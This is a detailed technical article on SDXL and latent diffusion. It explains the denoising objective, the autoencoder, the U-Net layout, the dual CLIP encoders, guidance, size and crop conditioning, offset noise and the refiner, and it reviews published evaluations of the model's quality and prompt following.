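# SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL) and the scaling of latent diffusion for images

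## How latent diffusion turns text into an image

SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL) is a text-to-image model, which produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Stability AI released it in July 2023 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the model's parameters. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) presented it in *SDXL* as an open rival to commercial image generators whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Other people then used its weights as the base for many models, including abusive ones.

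Most of SDXL's design comes from earlier work. It is a latent diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step from a compressed version of the image instead of from its pixels.

### Removing noise step by step

Training begins with real images. Take an image x0, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and add to each number a random amount from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². The result is x0 + n, where n is the noise. A small σ gives a grainy picture, and a large enough σ gives something practically indistinguishable from pure noise. A neural network D, the denoiser, receives the noisy image, the noise level and any extra information c, such as the prompt. (The general name for such extra information is conditioning.) It outputs an estimate of the clean image. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make this quantity as small as possible, on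 average over many images and noise levels:

λ(σ) · ‖D(x0 + n; σ, c) − x0‖²

The part between the bars is the difference between the estimate and the true image, which is squared and summed over all the numbers. The weight λ(σ) sets how much each noise level counts. Podell and colleagues set it to 1/σ² and take the notation from *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022).

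SDXL's weight of 1/σ² connects its training to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which trained a network to predict the noise instead of the image. The two tasks are equivalent because subtracting the predicted noise from the input gives the predicted image. With this weight, the squared error on the image equals the squared error on the noise after scaling the noise to unit variance.

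Diffusion models remove noise in steps because a single step from pure noise would produce a blur. A heavily noised input could have come from many different clean images, and the guess that minimises squared error is their average. Karras and colleagues calculated the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and found that its output approaches the mean of the whole dataset as the noise grows.

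Sampling, the process that generates a new image, avoids this by moving only part of the way each time. It starts from pure noise x at the highest noise level. At each step the network computes its estimate D, and the sampler lowers the noise level from σ to a smaller σ′ with the rule

x′ = D + (σ′/σ) · (x − D)

Suppose one number in the image is 10, the network's estimate for it is 2, and the step halves the noise level. The new value is 2 + 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 6. The network then runs again on this slightly cleaner image. Its next estimate is sharper because fewer clean images are consistent with the input. Large shapes settle before texture does. At the final step the new noise level, σ′, is zero, so the estimate becomes the image.

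Ho and colleagues ran their network 1,000 times per image. Karras and colleagues treated the rule above as the crudest way to solve a differential equation. They replaced it with a more accurate solver and got better results on CIFAR-10 with 35 runs per image. Their sampler also improved the results of networks that other groups had already trained. Users can therefore largely choose the sampler and the number of steps after training.

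### Working on a compressed image

Even when there are few steps, each one runs a large network over the entire image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 graphics processor, and that generating 50,000 images takes about five days on the newer A100. The paper argues that much of this computation is wasted. Most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive, yet a pixel-based network has to process all of them.

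Rombach and colleagues' remedy was to put an autoencoder in front of the diffusion model. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses the image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns that grid back into pixels. They trained this pair first, on reconstruction alone. Minimising pixel-by-pixel error tends to blur the reconstructions, so they used a loss that compares images by their perceptual features, together with another network trained to tell reconstructed patches from real ones. They also tried a mild penalty, borrowed from the variational autoencoder, that pulls the latent values towards a standard bell curve. Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models* that a randomly chosen latent often decodes to nonsense in a plain autoencoder, and that such a penalty makes the latent space smoother, with fewer holes.

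Once the autoencoder is trained, its parameters stay fixed and the diffusion model trains only on latents. The account of noise removal still applies, except that x0 now stands for a latent. During generation, the decoder runs once, after the last denoising step.

SDXL's latent contains 48 times fewer numbers than the image it represents. A 1024×1024 colour image has three values per pixel, or 3,145,728 numbers. Its latent is a 128×128 grid with four values per position, or 65,536 numbers. The latent has 64 times fewer positions than the image has pixels, so the network operations that compare every position with every other process 4,096 (64²) times fewer pairs.

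How far can one compress before quality suffers? Answering that takes a score for image quality, and the usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Both sets go through Inception, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection, and the evaluator records the network's internal features for each image. Each set then has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the score is the distance between the two corresponding bell curves:

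FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Here Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and identical statistics give zero. Heusel and colleagues tested the measure by damaging real images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and the score rose steadily with the damage. FID evaluates a set of images rather than a single image, and it does not measure whether an image matches its prompt. The score also depends on the reference set. The CIFAR-10 model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images.

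Rombach and colleagues used FID to compare models that shrank each side of the image by factors of 1 (pixel-based, with no compression), 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with the same computing budget for each. The models with little or no compression improved slowly. At a factor of 32, quality soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had discarded too much information. Factors of 4 to 16 worked well, and after two million training steps on ImageNet, the factor-8 model was 38 FID points better than the pixel-based one. In a separate test on filling in missing parts of images, latent models ran at least 2.7 times faster than the pixel-based model. SDXL also uses a factor of 8.

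The diffusion model cannot restore detail lost when the autoencoder compresses an image into a latent. Rombach and colleagues warned that the autoencoder could become a bottleneck in tasks that need fine pixel accuracy.

### How the prompt reaches the image

The denoising network in SDXL and its predecessors is a U-Net, a design that Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, created to outline cells in microscope images. That task requires wide context to recognise an object and exact position to trace its edge, and denoising requires both too. A U-Net repeatedly halves the resolution of its grid while increasing the number of features it stores at each position, then returns to full resolution. At each level on the way up, the network also receives a copy of the features from the same level on the way down, so fine detail can bypass the coarsest grid. Ho and colleagues adopted this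 design for diffusion and also fed in the noise level, so that one network can handle every step.

Most of a U-Net consists of convolutions, which combine each position with its near neighbours. Transformer blocks do the long-range work. Inside such a block, positions of the image first exchange information with each other (self-attention) and then draw on the words of the prompt (cross-attention). The formula for cross-attention, as Rombach and colleagues built it into the U-Net, is

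Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each position in the image supplies a query, a row of Q. Each word or word fragment of the prompt supplies a key, a row of K, and a value, a row of V. The block multiplies a position's query with every key to get one score per word, and divides by √d, where d is the length of the vectors, to keep the scores moderate. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If the prompt had only two words, and "hat" scored 2 at some position while "table" scored 0, their weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The position's output is the weighted average of the words' values, in this case mostly information about the hat. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are learned in training, without labels showing which region belongs to which word.

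The keys and values come from a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. Rombach and colleagues trained theirs from scratch alongside the U-Net in a text-to-image model with 1.45 billion parameters. Stable Diffusion, the direct predecessor of SDXL, uses a ready-made encoder from CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced as a system for matching pictures with captions.

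CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. As *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes, training takes a batch of N pairs and compares every image with every text. It raises the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) for the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. The text vectors therefore carry information about what things look like before any image generator uses them.

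The method has a weakness with prompts that describe several objects. To separate "a blue hat and red gloves" from "a red hat and blue gloves", training would need both versions in the same batch, but a batch of random captions seldom contains both. Podell and colleagues suspect that this contributes to images in which colours appear on the wrong object.

### Classifier-free guidance

A network with cross-attention can still follow its prompt only loosely. The first fix, classifier guidance, used a separate image classifier to push each step towards the wanted category, but that classifier had to learn from noisy images and could handle only a fixed list of categories. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to do without it. During training they blanked out the conditioning at random, for example 10% of the time, so that one network learned to denoise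 both with and without it. During sampling the network runs twice per step, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

D_w = (1 + w) · D(with prompt) − w · D(without prompt)

Suppose the network predicts 0.6 for one number in the latent with the prompt and 0.4 without it. With a guidance strength of w = 2, the result is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.0. Guidance therefore increases the prompt's effect on the prediction from 0.2 to 0.6. With w = 0, the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt, 0.6.

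Software often expresses the same thing with a scale s = 1 + w, as does *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022). The "cfg-scale 8.0" used for many of SDXL's published samples then corresponds to w = 7, which would take the number in the example to 2.0, well outside both predictions. Such overshoot may be why Ho and Salimans saw oversaturated colours in strongly guided images.

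Ho and Salimans measured the effect on 128×128-pixel ImageNet images, using category labels instead of prompts. They reported FID and the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier labels each image with high confidence and the images cover many categories.

| Guidance strength w | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
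| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both scores. With more guidance, individual images become still more recognisable, but the set loses variety, which worsens FID. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between variety and agreement with the prompt.

Guidance greatly improved text-to-image models. On captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, a guidance scale of only 1.5 improved the FID of Rombach and colleagues' text model from 23.31 to 12.63. They used a scale of 10 for the sample images in the same paper, so the scale that gives the best FID is evidently not the one people choose when they want a striking image that matches the prompt.

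### From latent diffusion to Stable Diffusion 2.1

Rombach and colleagues, most of them at LMU Munich, published latent diffusion in December 2021. Stable Diffusion, developed by the Munich group, Runway and Stability AI, followed in August 2022 with open weights. Version 1.5 came out that October and version 2.1 by the end of the year. Between those two versions, the U-Net grew only from 860 to 865 million parameters. The main change on the text side was a switch to an encoder from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Rombach and Blattmann later joined Stability AI and co-wrote the SDXL paper.

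Podell and colleagues set out to fix familiar faults in the older versions, which often cropped subjects, could produce blur and followed detailed prompts poorly. In a typical example, versions 1.5 and 2.1 were asked for a poster of a cat dressed as Napoleon, and both produced cats with part of the head outside the frame. Podell and colleagues trace this to training on randomly cropped images. Small training images posed another problem, because enlarging them risked teaching the model to produce blur, while discarding those below 512 pixels, as was done for version 1.5, wasted data.

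## How SDXL is built, trained and sampled

Podell and colleagues kept Stable Diffusion's three-part design (text encoder, U-Net and autoencoder) but changed each part. They also gave the U-Net new inputs describing the size and cropping of each training image, and trained an optional second model to improve the finished latent.

### A larger U-Net with attention at coarser levels

SDXL's U-Net has 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 860 million in version 1.5. Podell and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to additional transformer blocks and to the longer text vectors that these blocks take as input. The channel multipliers [1, 2, 4] give the number of features per position at each level, from finest to coarsest, as multiples of 320. The list [0, 2, 10] gives the number of consecutive transformer blocks wherever a level uses attention. Version 1.5 has four levels, with multipliers [1,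 2, 4, 4] and one transformer block wherever attention is used. SDXL drops the coarsest of these levels, uses no attention at the finest, and puts most of its transformer blocks at its own coarsest level.

For a 1024×1024 image, the levels look like this:

| Level | Grid | Features per position | Transformer blocks in a row | Pairs one self-attention layer would compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest | 128×128 | 320 | 0 | 268 million |
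| Middle | 64×64 | 640 | 2 | 16.8 million |
| Coarsest | 32×32 | 1,280 | 10 | 1.05 million |

The last column shows the reason for this arrangement. The computation required for self-attention grows with the square of the number of positions. The finest grid has 16,384 positions and the coarsest has 1,024, so a layer on the coarsest grid compares 256 times fewer pairs. Even ten blocks there compare about 26 times fewer pairs than a single block on the finest grid would. The number of parameters in a block depends on the features per position, not on the size of the grid, so a designer can add many parameters at the coarsest level with a moderate amount of computation.

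The idea comes from *simple diffusion* (Hoogeboom, Heek and Salimans, 2023), a paper on pixel-based models. It compares the memory that one convolutional layer needs on two grids, for a batch of 1,024 images. On a 256×256 grid with 128 features per position, the layer's output takes 16 GB. On a 16×16 grid with 1,024 features, it takes 0.5 GB. The wider layer has 64 times as many parameters, but they bring its total to only 0.7 GB, so about 23 coarse layers fit in the memory of one fine layer. The paper also reports that enlarging the network at the 16×16 level alone improved image quality.

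*One-Step is Enough* (2024) describes the same layout in SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL trained to sample in one to four steps. It counts 11 places in the U-Net where transformer blocks bring in the prompt. Five are at the middle level, with two blocks each, and six are at the coarsest, with ten each, for a total of 70 blocks. The finest level has none. Each position on the middle grid covers 16×16 pixels of the final image, and each position on the coarsest covers 32×32, so individual words affect smaller details only indirectly, through features passed up from the coarser levels.

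Later attempts to make SDXL smaller or faster give mixed evidence about how useful its coarse blocks are. *Teacher-Feature Drifting* (2026) distilled SDXL into a one-step generator and got the best results with features from the coarse part of the U-Net, but *Progressive Knowledge Distillation Of Stable Diffusion XL Using Layer Level Loss* (2024) found many transformer layers redundant. Podell and colleagues also briefly tried replacing the U-Net with networks built mainly from transformer blocks, but saw no immediate benefit.

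### Two text encoders

SDXL runs each prompt through two frozen text encoders: OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses, and the larger OpenCLIP ViT-bigG. For each token (a word or word fragment), the second-to-last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers in the first encoder and 1,280 in the second. SDXL joins the two vectors end to end, so cross-attention receives 2,048 numbers per token, compared with 768 in version 1.5 and 1,024 in version 2.1. Together the encoders have 817 million parameters, almost as many as the U-Net of version 1.5.

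The bigG encoder also supplies a pooled vector of 1,280 numbers that represents the entire prompt. SDXL applies a learned transformation to this vector and adds the result to the vector that encodes the current noise level. The U-Net uses the sum at every resolution, so a summary of the prompt reaches even the finest grid, where there is no cross-attention.

CLIP training places images and texts in a common space, so an image's vector can replace the pooled text vector. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Podell and colleagues made this substitution and retrained only the layer that feeds the vector into the U-Net. After a short training run, SDXL could take an image and a text prompt together. In one example, it applied the layout of an image grid to new content.

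### Image size as an input

Training for version 1.5 discarded small images. Doing the same for SDXL would have removed 39% of the data, even if the minimum were only 256 pixels, to match the 256×256 images used in its first training stage.

Podell and colleagues kept the small images, enlarged them and conditioned the U-Net on each image's original height and width. The network can then associate the resulting blur with small original sizes. When generating an image, the user enters a large size to get a sharp result.

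SDXL encodes the two numbers in the same way as the noise level. Each number m becomes a vector of 256 values, made up of cos(mω) and sin(mω) at 128 frequencies ω from 1 down to about 1/10,000. The high frequencies distinguish neighbouring values of m, and the low ones indicate its rough magnitude.

To test the idea, Podell and colleagues trained three smaller models on ImageNet at 512×512 pixels, using category labels instead of prompts, and generated 5,000 images from each.

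| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Only images of at least 512 pixels per side | 43.84 | 110.64 |
| All images, no size conditioning | 39.76 | 211.50 |
| All images, with size conditioning | 36.53 | 215.34 |

Keeping the small images improved FID by 4.1 points, and size conditioning improved it by another 3.2. Nearly all of the gain in Inception score came from the extra data. The test probably exaggerates the harm of discarding images, though. The 512-pixel minimum left only 70,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, and Podell and colleagues attribute the first model's poor result to overfitting on this small set. Comparing the second and third models gives better evidence about size conditioning, because both used the same images. But both were small models that used category labels, and there is no equivalent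 test on SDXL.

The SDXL paper demonstrates the effect of the size input with sample images. With the same prompt and starting noise, raising the size input from 64×64 to 512×512 made a robot painted on a brick wall visibly sharper. The images come from the intermediate model trained up to 512×512 pixels, which Podell and colleagues chose because the effect is harder to see after the final training stage.

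### Cropping and aspect ratio

All images in a training batch must have the same dimensions, so training software usually resizes each image until its shorter side fits and then crops it at a random position along the longer side. This random cropping caused older models to generate images with cut-off heads. SDXL still crops randomly because this adds variety to the data, but it also gives the network the position of each crop.

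Take an image 600 pixels high and 900 wide, and a training size of 256×256. The procedure runs as follows:

1. It records the original size, (600, 900).
2. It shrinks the image by a factor of 256/600, to 256×384.
3. The image is wider than it is high, so the top crop is 0. The software draws the left crop at random from 0 to 384 − 256 = 128. Suppose it draws 90.
4. It cuts out the 256 columns that start at position 90.
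5. The U-Net trains on this square, with the size (600, 900) and the crop (0, 90) as conditioning.

At sampling time, Podell and colleagues set the crop coordinates to (0, 0). They reason that most pictures in large datasets have their subject near the centre, so an uncropped picture will usually show all of it. A wide image can also have coordinates of (0, 0) if its crop window happened to start at the left edge, but a square image always has them because there is no surplus to cut off. A square size combined with a zero crop therefore corresponds to a complete picture. Other coordinates simulate cropping, and in samples from the 512×512 model they moved an astronaut riding a pig partly out of the frame.

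The last training stage added images of many shapes. Podell and colleagues sorted them into 40 buckets, with dimensions from 512×2048 to 2048×512. All sides are multiples of 64, and each bucket's dimensions give close to 1024² pixels. Every batch comes from a single bucket, and the model receives the bucket's height and width as a third pair of inputs. NovelAI, which offers an image generator based on Stable Diffusion, had already used buckets to avoid cropping.

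Buckets leave much less to crop. The 600×900 image from the example fits best into the 832×1216 bucket. Enlarged just enough to cover the bucket, it measures 832×1248, so the left crop can range only from 0 to 32, instead of 0 to 128 on a much smaller image. Podell and colleagues put the usual limit at 64 pixels. The final model still has the crop setting, partly because that was easier to implement, but the setting has much less effect than the samples from the 512×512 model suggest.

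The three pairs contain six numbers, which become 1,536 after conversion to sines and cosines. Together with the 1,280 numbers of the pooled text vector, they form a list of 2,816 numbers. The U-Net receives this list at each step, along with the noise level and the words of the prompt.

### A retrained autoencoder

Podell and colleagues kept the architecture of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder but retrained it from scratch, with batches of 256 images instead of 9. They kept a running average of the network's weights during training and used it as the final model. To compare the new autoencoder with its predecessors, they compressed and restored photographs from MS-COCO at 256×256 pixels.

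| Autoencoder | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Reconstruction FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 23.4 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 5.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 24.5 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 4.7 |
| SDXL | 24.7 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 4.4 |

PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures. SDXL's autoencoder is best on all four scores, but its margin over version 2.x is small. Its PSNR is 1.3 higher than version 1.x's, which corresponds to roughly a quarter less squared error. It is 0.2 higher than version 2.x's, which corresponds to a reduction of less than 5%.

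In a side experiment, Podell and colleagues found that averaging the weights helped in every setting, while the large batch gave mixed results. After 500,000 updates, the model with a batch of 256 had a reconstruction FID of 7.35, compared with 8.85 for a batch of 8. But small batches are quicker to process, and in about the same training time the small-batch model completed 1.9 million updates and reached an FID of 5.57. All of these models were still improving, so the experiment doesn't show which batch size would be better in a full-length run.

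### Three stages of training

Podell and colleagues trained the U-Net at increasing resolution on an internal dataset, which they describe only by its image dimensions. The first stage lasted 600,000 steps at 256×256 pixels, with 2,048 images per step, or about 1.23 billion images in total, counting repeats. Another 200,000 steps followed at 512×512, and then the stage with many aspect ratios at about 1024² pixels, whose length the paper does not give. At 256×256 pixels the latent is only 32×32, with one-sixteenth as many positions as at full size, so most of the training steps took comparatively little compute.

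The final stage also used offset noise, a change to the noise that training adds. It addresses a fault which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, traced in Stable Diffusion. The older models produced images of medium brightness even for prompts such as "Solid black color". The cause is that the highest noise level in training does not quite erase the image. In the scaling that Lin and colleagues use, the network's input at that level is

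x = 0.068 · x0 + 0.998 · ε

where x0 is the clean latent and ε is noise with variance one. A remainder of 0.068 seems negligible, and for any single position it is. Averages are different. Over the 16,384 positions of a 128×128 latent, independent noise almost cancels, and its mean typically deviates from zero by only 1/128, or 0.008. If the mean of a latent channel is 1, the remainder shifts the input's mean by 0.068, almost nine times as much. The network can therefore read overall brightness from its input during training, and it learns to do so. Sampling starts from pure noise with a mean near zero, which the network treats as a sign of medium brightness.

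Offset noise hides this clue. For each channel c of the latent, training draws one additional random number δ and adds a fraction of it to the noise at every position:

ε′ = ε + 0.05 · δ_c

SDXL sets the constant to 0.05. The mean of the noise then varies by about 0.05 instead of 0.008, which is comparable to the image's contribution of 0.068. The input's mean therefore no longer reliably indicates brightness, and the network must be able to change the brightness.

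Lin and colleagues call this a trick that leaves the underlying fault in place and may make images too bright or too dark. They proposed changing the noise levels so that the noisiest training inputs are pure noise. The network then needs a different prediction target, since predicting the noise is trivial when the input contains nothing else. With these changes and two smaller ones to sampling, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced very dark and very bright images when prompted. Its FID was 21.66, against 22.96 for a model they trained on the same data without the changes.

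SDXL kept the old noise levels, and Podell and colleagues acknowledge that it needs offset noise for attractive results. They suggested the continuous noise levels of Karras and colleagues for future models. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes how NovelAI instead retrained SDXL along the lines Lin and colleagues had proposed. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (Kutsuna, 2024) gave offset noise a better theoretical basis by deriving a similar training rule from a consistent probability model, in which the size of the extra noise depends on the noise level. Kutsuna tested the rule on synthetic data.

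### Sampling and the refiner

For a square image, the usual settings are an original size and target size of 1024×1024 and a crop of (0, 0). Podell and colleagues used 50 denoising steps for many of their published samples. Classifier-free guidance requires two U-Net predictions per step, or 100 per image.

The base model sometimes produces images with poor local detail. Podell and colleagues therefore trained a refiner, a separate diffusion model that works on the same latents. They trained it on high-quality, high-resolution images and only on the 200 lowest of the 1,000 noise levels. The refiner doesn't have to create a composition from pure noise, so all of its capacity can go into the last part of denoising. It receives the prompt only through the bigG encoder and has an additional input for an aesthetic score, a rating of how attractive an image is.

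In the procedure that Podell and colleagues first described, the base model completes its latent, and the pipeline then adds fresh noise to it, up to the 200th level at most. The refiner removes this noise step by step, using the same prompt. Calculated from Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the input at the 200th level is about

x = 0.87 · x0 + 0.49 · ε

The original latent still dominates the noisy input, and large shapes remain recognisable because they extend over many positions, so the refiner largely preserves them. Fine texture is much harder to recover from the noise, so the refiner can redraw it. In the published comparisons, the improvement is clearest in faces and detailed backgrounds, such as a distant view of a flooded New York, and participants in a user study preferred the refined images.

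Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card* also describes a more direct method, in which the base model stops early and passes its still noisy latent to the refiner to finish. In the example code, the base model performs the first 80% of 40 steps (32) and the refiner the last 20% (8). This split matches the refiner's training on the lowest fifth of the noise levels. Adding noise to a finished latent is slightly slower because the refiner repeats steps that the base model has already completed.

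Using the refiner requires a second large model. Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0* gives 3.5 billion parameters for the base model with its encoders and 6.6 billion for the whole pipeline. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 7 GB for the base model and 13 GB for both, or somewhat less if they share an encoder and the autoencoder, as in the example code. The announcement recommends consumer graphics cards with 8 GB of memory and presents the two-stage design as a way to avoid excessive computing demands. By this arithmetic, such a card can hold the base model's weights but not both models at once. The model card advises users with little graphics memory to move parts of the model to the computer's main memory. Podell and colleagues were more candid, writing that loading two large models makes SDXL slower and less accessible. They named a single-stage model of equal quality as a goal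 for future work.

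## How much better SDXL was, and what caused the gain

### What people preferred

Stability AI's main evidence for SDXL is a user study in which participants picked their favourite among images from four models. They chose SDXL with the refiner 48.44% of the time, SDXL alone 36.93%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 7.91% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 6.71%. The two forms of SDXL together took 85% of the votes, where random choice would have given them half. The refiner made a smaller difference, with the refined form receiving 57% of those votes. Podell and colleagues do not report how many people took part or how many prompts they used, so the uncertainty in these percentages is unknown.

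The SDXL paper gives more detail about its comparison with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The comparison used five random prompts from each category of PartiPrompts, a public collection that sorts prompts by category and by type of difficulty. Midjourney v5.1 and SDXL 0.9, a pre-release version, each generated four images per prompt, and workers on an Amazon labelling service voted on which model followed the prompt better. SDXL won 54.9% of 17,153 comparisons.

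With that many independent votes, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. But the votes were on a small number of prompts, and different prompts could have shifted the result by more than that. SDXL won in four of six categories and won or tied in seven of ten types of difficulty. The workers judged only adherence to the prompt, so the result doesn't show which model's images looked better.

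### Why FID gave the opposite answer

SDXL had the worst FID of the three Stable Diffusion versions. Podell and colleagues calculated FID on 10,000 image-caption pairs from MS-COCO, at several guidance scales. They also found that SDXL had only a slightly better CLIP score than its predecessors. This score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and its prompt.

Podell and colleagues attribute SDXL's poor FID on MS-COCO to the metric. They cite Kirstain and colleagues, who found that models with better FID on that dataset tended to make less attractive images. This is plausible, because a model that has learned dramatic light and careful composition makes images that look less like MS-COCO's everyday photographs. Podell and colleagues still trust FID on ImageNet, because the classifier used to compute it was trained on ImageNet.

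Human judgements from outside Stability AI also favour SDXL, which matters because a developer has an interest in dismissing an unfavourable score. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected these judgements for GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of 553 short prompts about objects, colours, numbers and positions. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority verdict counted. SDXL succeeded on 56.6% of the prompts and version 2.1 on 42.5%.

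### Concept bleeding

GenEval normally scores images automatically, using an object detector to find the objects, CLIP to identify their colours, and the objects' outlines to check their positions. For SDXL and version 2.1, Kamath and colleagues found that the automatic scores were within about three points of human scores, so the scores for single categories are a fair guide to where SDXL improved. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) reports these category scores alongside those of Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL's successor.

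| Category | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Colour of one object | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Relative position | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
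| Overall | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

SDXL is much better than Stable Diffusion 2.1 at putting two requested objects into one picture. It is slightly worse at counting, and it still usually fails to arrange objects as requested.

The row for two coloured objects, which GenEval calls colour attribution, gives a measure of what Podell and colleagues call concept bleeding. In one of their samples, a penguin that should have had a blue hat and red gloves got a red hat and blue gloves. In another, the orange of a sweater spread to a pair of sunglasses. SDXL draws both objects 74% of the time and colours an object correctly 85% of the time. If it handled each colour independently, it would succeed on 0.74 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 53%, of the colour attribution prompts. It succeeds on 23%. The comparison is rough because the prompts in the three categories differ, but it suggests that most of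 the failures come from assigning colours to objects, not from drawing the objects.

Podell and colleagues suspect that the text encoders cause SDXL to apply some adjectives to the wrong objects. They point out that CLIP's training batches lack contrasting captions, and that CLIP compresses a whole caption into a single vector, which may not preserve which adjective belongs to which noun.

Two experiments on Stable Diffusion 3 suggest that this is only part of the cause. In the first, Esser and colleagues trained two small models, one on the original captions and one on an equal mix of original and machine-written captions. The mix raised the score for colour attribution from 11.75% to 24.75% and the score for position from 6.5% to 18%. Web captions often name only the main subject, and a network can't learn to place colours from captions that omit them.

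In the second experiment, Esser and colleagues switched off T5, a language model that Stable Diffusion 3 uses as a third text encoder alongside two CLIP encoders. Raters still preferred the images made without T5 for prompt following in 46% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. T5 helped more with very detailed prompts and with written text. CLIP's vectors therefore contain enough information for a generator to follow most prompts fairly well.

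### Testing the U-Net on its own

SDXL changed the U-Net, the text encoders, the autoencoder, the conditioning and the training data at once, so comparing finished models can't show which change helped. Li, Zou and colleagues (2024) isolated the U-Net in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained several U-Net designs from scratch on the same 250 million image-text pairs, at 256×256 pixels. Every design used SDXL's autoencoder and a single OpenCLIP text encoder, with no size or crop inputs.

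The main measure was TIFA, which tests whether an image shows what its prompt describes. For each of about 4,000 prompts, a language model writes questions, such as what colour an object is, and the expected answers. A second model then answers these questions about the generated image. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones, so it can't exceed 1.

| U-Net | Features per position at the finest level | Parameters (billions) | Multiply-add operations per prediction (billions) |
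|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 320 | 0.87 | 86 |
| Version 2, widened | 512 | 2.19 | 219 |
| SDXL | 320 | 2.39 | 198 |
| SDXL, rearranged | 320 | 1.32 | 143 |

SDXL's U-Net reached a TIFA score of 0.82 within 150,000 steps, a sixth as many as version 2's U-Net needed and a third as many as the widened one needed. Each step takes more than twice as much computation as with version 2. Li and colleagues put the total computation at half of version 2's, but the figures in the table work out to about 40%. SDXL's U-Net later reached 0.84, the best score among the existing U-Nets.

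The widened version 2 has almost as many parameters as SDXL's U-Net, so SDXL's advantage can't come from size alone. Li and colleagues varied width (the number of features) and depth (the number of consecutive transformer blocks) separately. Increasing either one helped, but depth gave more improvement per parameter. A narrow SDXL design with 0.42 billion parameters beat version 2's U-Net, which has twice as many.

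SDXL's arrangement of transformer blocks was not the most efficient, though. A rearranged design has four blocks in a row at both the middle and the coarsest level, where SDXL has two and ten. This makes it 45% smaller and cuts computation by 28%. It nearly matched SDXL's TIFA score, and it reached the same score 1.7 times faster in training. But TIFA mostly concerns large objects, and no person rated these images, so SDXL's extra blocks might improve details that a 256-pixel test can't capture.

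Li and colleagues also found large effects outside the U-Net. Replacing version 2's autoencoder with SDXL's improved every measure of the generated images, although the two autoencoders are about equally good at reconstructing photographs. Filtering a billion noisy image-text pairs down to 250 million made the generated images more attractive without hurting TIFA, which measures prompt following. Machine-written captions raised the TIFA score of version 2's U-Net from 0.810 to 0.835 after 250,000 steps, close to the best score of SDXL's U-Net, which has nearly three times as many parameters. In the same test, FID got worse, from 17.9 to 18.9, but the images scored higher on a model trained to predict human preferences.

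Li and colleagues then fitted curves to the best results at each scale. For total training compute C, in billions of operations, the TIFA score S follows

S = 0.47 · C^0.02

Ten times the compute multiplies the score by 10^0.02, or 1.047, so a score of 0.80 would rise to about 0.84. Doubling the compute raises the score by only 1.4%.

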